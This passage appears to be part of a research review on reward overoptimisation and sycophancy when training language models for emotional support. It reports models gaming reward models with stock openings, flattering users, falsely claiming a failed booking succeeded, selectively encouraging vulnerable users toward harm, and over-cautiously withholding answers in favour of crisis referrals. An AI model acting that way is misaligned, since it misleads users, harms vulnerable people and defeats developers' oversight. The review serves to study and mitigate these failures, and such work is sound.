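Quality falls only if the score's errors are of a different kind. A few errors might be enormous, so that the highest-scoring reply among thousands is the one with the largest error, and its quality is no better than average. Or some feature might raise a reply's score while making the reply worse. Unearned reassurance could easily do this, since a rater may like how it sounds.

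Suppose that one reply in 100 promises the grieving help-seeker that everything will work out, and that this promise adds 10 points to the score but takes 3 points off the true quality. Everything else stays as before:

| Replies to choose from | Winners containing the promise | Average score | Average quality |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 8% | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 15% | 3.6 | 0.6 |
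| 64 | 47% | 6.6 | −0.5 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of eight replies improves results overall, despite the occasional false promise. With 64 replies, nearly half of those chosen contain the promise, and choosing by score gives worse results than choosing at random. The score still rises steadily, so a developer who tracked only the score would not notice the decline.

Gao and colleagues point out that random errors of the first kind can't make quality fall as the score rises. Quality did fall in their experiments, which they attribute mainly to replies unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Length may also correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, and padding an answer doesn't make it informative.

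### How far is too far?

To measure how hard they have optimised, researchers use the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. Best-of-n selection has a simple formula for this distance:

distance = ln n − (n − 1)/n

A reply that outscores a fraction F of the starting model's replies becomes n × F^(n−1) times as likely under best-of-n selection. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected replies gives the formula. The distance is 1.8 for the best of 16 replies and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

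Gao and colleagues needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one. Writing d for the square root of the distance, they found that the true score changed roughly as follows:

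best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constant a reflects how fast quality improves at first, and b reflects how much the score's flaws reduce that improvement. With a at 1 and b at 0.25, best-of-n selection does best at a distance of 4, or about 150 replies, where it gains 1.0. Choosing from 22,000 replies would gain only 0.75.

The researchers chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training and peaked at about the same distance from the starting model. Distances aren't comparable between methods, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same improvement.

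These curves show the harm done by imitating a rater imperfectly. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, they leave out the rater's own mistakes. Those mistakes could be the larger problem in emotional support, where experts barely predict how recipients feel about a reply.

### Later evidence

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved away from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. With weak penalties, models often did best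 after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to get worse almost immediately.

The win rates that fell during offline training on PsyCoPref fit this pattern. A fall from the peak doesn't necessarily leave a model worse than it was before training. Xiao and colleagues trained 84 models with DPO on differently chosen pairs, and none did worse than its starting model.

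A more recent revision concerns the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of K and ln M)

where K is the distance from the starting model and M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Once K exceeds ln M, the data can't support any further gain, and more optimisation risks making things worse. (Strictly, M should count only comparisons relevant to the message being answered, so the safe distance is shorter than ln M suggests.) By this formula, increasing the data from 3,000 comparisons to 30,000 raises the best achievable gain by only about 13%.

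The researchers tested the effect of M using 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The square-root formula fitted well, even with about a third of the labels randomly reversed, although a plain logarithm often fitted nearly as well. They haven't tested the formula with human labels, or on models whose weights change during training.

### A counselling model that began with "Okay"

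The most direct evidence from support conversations comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at the health company Sword Health, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a counsellor's next reply. Their reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' annotations, so the experiment began with better labels than most. They ran 200 training steps with 512 replies each and tested the model during training on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations.

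The reward model's score kept rising throughout training, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell, averaging 3.39 over the last quarter. The largest drop was in what MindEval calls AI-specific communication quality, which fell from 3.29 to 2.52, while the other four areas fell by between 0.12 and 0.25. MindEval is also only an estimate of quality, but the model wasn't trained on it, so the widening gap between the two scores is good evidence of overoptimisation.

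The share of replies starting with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. One such reply is harmless, and a psychologist comparing two replies might reasonably prefer it, but a help-seeker who hears "Okay" at the start of most replies would probably find them impersonal. The reward model scores each reply separately, so the score doesn't reflect how often the model has used the same opening with other people. When the researchers trained a model to write stories, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt.

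### Other habits in support conversations

Longer replies are well documented in counselling, and were the main reason Zhang and colleagues' model lost to GPT-4o on clarity. In general dialogue, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples of both wordy and overly cautious replies. One cautious reply refuses to give advice on self-harm, then recommends sleep and a network of supportive people. A person in distress could take that as a rejection.

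The evidence for stock phrases of validation is less direct. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes models trained to continue conversations, with a small Qwen model as the judge. They learned to reaffirm details unnecessarily, repeat recent turns word for word and write long, excessively polite monologues. Support models could plausibly develop similar habits, especially if an empathy classifier scores "I know how you feel" as empathetic in any context, but this remains a guess until someone counts such phrases during training.

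Some forms of excessive questioning have been documented. Baldo and colleagues found that their counselling model combined several questions into one, and the models in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* asked for needless clarification. It is plausible that a support model would also ask "How did that make you feel?" turn after turn, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

A model trained on user reactions can learn to end conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained to earn "love" reactions. These models ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions, and the share of their messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to as much as 2.8%. Users tend to send a "love" reaction as a conversation ends, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. A support model trained on gratitude might similarly learn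 to end the conversation while the person still has something to say.

The "Okay" openings are evidence of uniform style, which researchers working on emotional support treat as a known risk. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *PEER* that maximising a reward reduces variety and pushes replies towards templates. Their method gives less reward to a reply that closely resembles the other candidates or earlier parts of the conversation. They report better empathy without a loss of variety. This should help with repetition that a similarity measure can detect, but a model could still follow the same sequence of sympathy, paraphrase and question in different words.

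### KL penalties, early stopping and length limits

A KL penalty discourages a model from moving away from its starting point, whether the changes are good or bad. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked much like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting point, models trained with the penalty scored higher on the small reward model than those trained without it, but their true scores were not measurably better. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

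A bad habit can also spread despite the penalty. Suppose "Okay" opens 1% of replies at first and adds half a point to the score. With β at 0.1, the optimal model multiplies the odds of that opening by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148, so it opens 60% of replies. The penalty for this change averages only 0.21 points per reply. A stronger penalty would prevent it, but would hold back improvements worth half a point just as much.

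Early stopping takes little effort and would have prevented most of the decline in Baldo and colleagues' counselling model, but it is hard to know when to stop. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between the quality of a model's summaries and either its DPO loss or its accuracy at picking the preferred response. A developer therefore needs to check quality regularly with a separate measure. Stopping at the peak also gives up anything the model could have learned from further training with a better reward, and it doesn't remove bad habits the model has already learned.

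Controlling for length addresses only one symptom of overoptimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, the models still overoptimised, perhaps more than before. Smaller models relied more on length, which matters because many support models in research have 8 billion parameters or fewer. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, a length-based reward led to new ways of exploiting the judge. Zhang and colleagues had more success by asking for shorter replies after training. With that limit, results in the therapists' comparisons were better for clarity, safety and sensitivity to the client's stage of change.

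### More reward models and newer labels

Averaging several reward models helps if they make different mistakes. In the simple model with random errors, averaging four scores with independent errors raises the true quality of the best of 16 replies from 1.25 to 1.58. But if all four share half of the error variance, quality rises only to 1.39. Four reward models trained on GPT-4o's labels would all tend to learn GPT-4o's mistakes, and averaging can't remove those. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which combining reward models reduced overoptimisation but, according to the title of one, did not eliminate it.

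A second reward model can also measure something the first one misses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* suggests maximising "love" reactions only while a separate helpfulness score stays high. This might stop a model from saying goodbye too soon, provided that doing so lowers the helpfulness score.

Fresh labels deal with the problem more directly, because raters can mark down a new habit once it appears. Gao and colleagues estimate that replacing the reward model k times over the same total distance d adds b × d × ln k to the true score. With a at 1, b at 0.25 and d at 4, four rounds would raise the gain from 2.6 to 4.0. They didn't test this estimate, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. New labels also can't correct the raters' own mistaken preferences.

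Online training doesn't always involve fresh judgments. PsyCoPref's online pairs, for example, still depended on GPT-4o's original labels. When Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the bad habits they had found, the model they were training still exploited it. Training on multi-turn conversations with a simulated user didn't prevent this either.

They had better results with a method called Dynalize, which changes the reward during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for suspicious patterns that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one new penalty each time. A smaller model then checks every reply against the current list, and each match costs half a point:

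reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

Late in training, the counselling model's average MindEval score was 3.84 with these penalties and 3.39 without them, although its reward model score was slightly lower with them (0.92 against 1.00). Its replies contained fewer than two of the listed habits on average with the penalties and more than four without them. Some habits never disappeared, and "Okay" spread just as before until a penalty explicitly covered it. The method can only penalise habits that the language model detects, and it may miss a familiar-sounding platitude.

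### A judge that played no part in training

The final safeguard is to evaluate the model with a judge that didn't supply the reward. The tricks in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, a much stronger model that the researchers had not used in training. A separate judge can reveal overoptimisation but doesn't prevent it, and may miss it if both judges have similar weaknesses. Judges can also disagree widely, as they did about CARE's quality.

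A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how reliable it will be during training. In the Echo-N1 project, Zhang and colleagues first used general-purpose language models to reward replies that sounded human. The reward kept rising while the replies became strange. The researchers collected these replies as a harder test for their own two judges. The judge given only the reply classified 90.6% of the hard examples correctly, compared with 31.3% for the judge that was also given the conversation.

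Training against the first judge, however, led to fluent replies that made no sense in context, and only the second judge was usable for training. The hard examples had come from attempts to fool a different judge, so they couldn't show how a model would exploit these judges.

An independent judge's scores also become less reliable when a developer repeatedly uses them to choose between models. A developer who tests 16 versions of a model and keeps the highest-scoring one has done best-of-16 selection against that judge, so the winning score is probably too high. For a fair final estimate, the developer needs ratings that were not used to choose the model, preferably from help-seekers.

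## Does training for warmth or approval make a model less truthful?

Help-seekers' ratings can be skewed because people often like replies that agree with them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on chatbots' habits, describes earlier work in which replies matching a user's stated view often earned higher preference ratings. Training on these ratings could therefore make a model less truthful. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

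Training for warmth might do similar damage even if nobody rewards agreement. People who want to be kind often soften the truth or tell white lies, and language models learn from what people write.

### Five models, made warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested at the University of Oxford whether training a model for warmth makes it less truthful. They used GPT-4o, Mistral Small, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, and versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

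The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, covering factual questions, technical help, creative writing and advice. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 of ChatGPT's replies to sound warmer without changing the meaning or the facts. They compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals, then fine-tuned each model on the warm versions. They tested the models after two passes through the data, when the gain in warmth was levelling off. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

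The original and warm models then answered questions from four sets: general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical exam questions reworded as questions about a relative (MedQA), and conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The last set had 125 questions and the others had 500 each. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human ones.

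The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*, a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replies that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model invites the user to explore "this intriguing piece of history together" and claims that declassified American documents support the idea that he escaped.

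The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", and sometimes a wrong answer that the user believed. The gap between the warm and original models changed as follows:

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.24 |
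| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no significant difference. Warm models made about 7 points more errors even when the user expressed no belief, so only about 4 points of the 11-point gap for false beliefs are extra sycophancy that came with warmth.

### Where do the 10 to 30 points come from?

According to the paper's summary, the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. But no average increase in the table exceeds 12.1 points, and the main one is below 10. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers arrived at the range, which presumably describes particular models on particular kinds of question, since the gap varied widely. A fairer short summary would be an increase of about 7 points on plain questions and 11 or 12 when the user is sad or mistaken.

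Another headline result is that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief. This is a relative increase. For example, a rise from 25% to 35% would be a 40% relative increase, or 10 percentage points.

Seven points is a large increase when the original model rarely makes mistakes. The relative increase averaged 60% across the four question sets and was largest on sets such as disinformation, where the original models made the fewest errors.

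### Was it really the warmth?

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had damaged the models in ways unrelated to tone. On tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters rather than 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.43 points to 6.99.

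In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the larger models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions. Telling the original models to be warm, in an instruction placed before the conversation, also led to more errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

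However, the cold replies are not a neutral comparison, because they were direct and concise as well as unemotional, and directness may help a model contradict people. The study lacked a control model trained on the same conversations with unaltered replies.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added that control this October. They built a larger dataset of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on either the original replies or warm rewrites:

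| Correct answers | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TruthfulQA, Llama | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| TruthfulQA, DeepSeek | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| TriviaQA, DeepSeek | 49% | 35% | 44% |

Training on the original replies caused most of the drop in accuracy. Training on warm rewrites lowered Llama's and Qwen's TriviaQA scores by another 4 points, but the warm version of DeepSeek scored 9 points higher than the version trained on the original replies. On MedQA, the two versions of each model scored within a point of each other. The researchers attribute the drop to the mismatch between long casual conversations and short factual tests.

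The new study's result seriously weakens the case against warmth for small models, but it doesn't overturn the Oxford result. In the Oxford study, too, the smallest model was the only one to lose general knowledge. Training the larger Oxford models on cold rewrites of the same kind of conversation did them little harm, which is hard to explain if any training on those conversations makes a model less accurate. The new study also used nearly ten times as many conversations and tested its models on multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas the Oxford models answered in their own words. Training a 32- or 70-billion-parameter model on the untouched replies would do much to settle the question.

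Shi, Mehreen and colleagues also found drawbacks to warmth in their other experiments. They trained the same three models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely, with every reply written warmly. Accuracy on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA barely changed, but scores on an honesty test fell by 9, 13 and 23 points. That test measures whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states without pressure.

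Both experiments used supervised fine-tuning on rewritten replies rather than training on ranked responses, so they can't show what happens when raters reward warmth. The closest evidence is a preliminary experiment in which Shi, Mehreen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on empathy. Its empathy scores rose, while its factual recall and honesty fell. This was one run of one model, but the setup is much closer to the training that developers of support models use.

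The tests also measured factual accuracy rather than the quality of support. Someone grieving their father might well ask a support model whether they can take a sleeping pill after two glasses of wine, but would rarely ask whether the Earth is flat. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models also affirmed users too readily when giving personal advice, which has no answer key. They acknowledge that their tests could overstate the danger if people seldom mix emotional disclosures with factual questions.

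### Keeping the warmth and the facts

One approach is to use warmth only where it helps. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues trained models to be direct about mathematics, logic and law, firm when resisting sycophancy, professional about medicine and safety, and warm in emotional support. All three models scored 7 to 29 points higher on honesty with this "adaptive" tone than with a warm tone throughout. The adaptive tone helped less with sycophancy, and on a test that forces a model to either agree with the user or not, the adaptive models still agreed more than 90% of the time.

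The approach also reduces empathy somewhat. The researchers measured empathy in six ways for each of the three models, and the version that was warm throughout came first in 17 of the 18 comparisons.

A bigger difficulty for emotional support is that one message can need two tones. The question about the sleeping pill calls for a plain medical answer and some kindness, but the researchers assigned tones to whole datasets instead of individual messages. They did test the models on factual questions with emotional remarks added. When the user sounded emotional, the untrained Llama's score on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, while the score with adaptive training fell only from 50% to 46%. The untrained model's score fell partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering, which leaves them without the facts just as agreeing with a mistake would.

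*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to separate warmth from compliance by combining warm fine-tuning with a persona that is low in agreeableness. The trained models were warmer and safer than the originals, but their scores on a general knowledge test fell modestly. The safety gains don't establish that the method protects factual accuracy.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, perhaps from skilled therapists. They leave open whether either approach would preserve both qualities.

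### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Warmth is a style that developers choose, but they can also train a model directly on users' approval. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gives its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what the model remembered about users, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users usually give a thumbs-down because of a real problem with a response, but they sometimes give a thumbs-up because the response agrees with them.

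OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and how models mirror their users, but its launch checks did not cover either of these or measure sycophancy. It gave the positive results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model.

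The trial with users was poorly suited to detecting this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which replies users preferred, and how much they used the model. If people reward agreement during training, they will probably reward it in the trial too, so a more sycophantic model can pass with a better score.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see problems with the model's behavior, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models early, and treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics are good.

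OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a better target, though someone who has come to depend on a flattering model might report being satisfied with it for months.

This account comes from OpenAI, the company responsible, which calls it an early assessment. OpenAI didn't publish results from versions trained with and without the thumbs-up reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that reward. Still, a company has little reason to falsely claim that it was wrong to overrule its own testers.

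### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on them over several rounds. Their training method learns from single replies marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of replies to compare.

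In one scenario, a user asked the model to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In therapy-like conversations, some users wanted to do something harmful and rewarded the model for supporting them. Its advice was almost entirely appropriate at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging these users.

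The most worrying result came when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. This behaviour would barely affect an average score, and standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed it too.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using LLM judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

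These users were artificial, and their background descriptions hinted strongly that they were gullible and dependent on the chatbot. Real vulnerability is harder to recognise. The experiment shows what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how many real users would give it. Still, a commercial chatbot's memory of past conversations may contain similar clues, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse.

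### What agreeable advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people mostly don't limit the damage from sycophancy by noticing it and discounting the advice.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in a separate set that were harmful or dishonest. The Reddit comparison is a little unfair to the models because the researchers chose only posts where the community had sided against the writer, which set the human approval rate at zero, but 51% is still high.

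The Decoder describes one case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular human answer was that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o found no fault and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or disagreed with it. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model for eight turns. The researchers had set the model to either take the participant's side or challenge them.

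| Sycophantic compared with challenging replies | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Belief in being right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received replies that challenged them, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies.

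Even so, people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again for similar questions, by 13% in the live conversations. Training a model on a preference dataset built from these ratings would teach it to take the user's side.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they can't show whether sycophantic advice is worse than no advice. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault. Some participants may have been right, in which case being less willing to apologise would not be a harm. The study also measured what people intended to do right after the conversation, not what they later did.

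Wanting to return is also weaker evidence of emotional reliance than a change in behaviour over time. The 28-day study of ChatGPT users described earlier was longer but also relied on stated preferences, so neither study can distinguish people who return for good advice from those who have stopped talking to friends.

### How far this applies to newer models

The Oxford and Stanford researchers tested models of the GPT-4o and Llama 3 generation, which newer models have replaced. Developers have known about sycophancy since at least the GPT-4o incident and may have reduced it, but independent evidence on the newest models is scarce. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* describes a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues that tested ten models in medical conversations, with users pushing back harder at each turn. How well a model resisted depended on the clinical task and on how it responded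 to the pressure. The models also ranked differently in SycEval, an earlier sycophancy test. A good result on one test is therefore a weak reason to trust a model in another setting, such as a long conversation about grief.

### Validating a feeling or endorsing a plan

Suppose the person whose father died adds: "They obviously want me gone, so I'm resigning tomorrow." This message expresses hurt, a belief about the manager and a plan. A supporter can validate the hurt without endorsing the belief or the plan:

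"No wonder that stung, on top of everything else. I can't tell from one remark whether your manager wants you gone. Could you ask what they meant before you resign?"

A sycophantic reply might open with the same sentence and continue: "You're right, they don't deserve you. Trust your gut and go." A rater looking for warmth could easily prefer this version, and a classifier that rewards sympathetic wording probably wouldn't score it lower. A developer could teach the model the difference with preference pairs in which both replies are equally warm but only the rejected one endorses the plan. These pairs would also keep the model from learning to associate honesty with coldness.

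The distinction is harder to maintain in practice. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which is one reason their experiments had no neutral condition. If a supporter comforts the person without mentioning the resignation, the person may conclude that resigning is fine. When a plan could do serious harm, the supporter probably has to voice the doubt.

### The case for warmth

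A correct answer doesn't help someone who has already closed the chat. A person who feels scolded may also leave out the most important fact, such as how much they have been drinking since a funeral. In the experiments on choosing a supporter described earlier, people who chose an AI expected it to be much less judgmental than a stranger. A cold or argumentative model would lose that advantage. If warmth leads people to disclose more, it could even make the advice more accurate, because the model would have more of the facts.

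Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest that taking the user's side distorts people's judgment, rather than a warm tone. In one experiment, they varied the style of the reply separately from its content. Replies that took the user's side made participants feel more in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, whether the style was warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Style itself had no significant effect on either measure. A model should therefore be able to disagree warmly, provided that training for warmth doesn't also teach it to agree.

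Direct evidence that warmth makes people accept good advice is weaker. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), participants rated moderately warm replies as slightly more competent than cold ones, but more warmth did not raise the ratings further. The replies' actual competence had a far larger effect. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found no average effect of warmth on ConfDiff, an outcome in its persuasion analysis. Any extra trust gained through warmth would also make wrong answers more convincing.

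People may not need much added warmth. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants rated a deliberately warm chatbot 5.66 for warmth on average and a neutral one 4.78, which the researchers take as a sign that people find chatbots warm by default. A developer could probably give up a little warmth for accuracy without most help-seekers finding the model cold.
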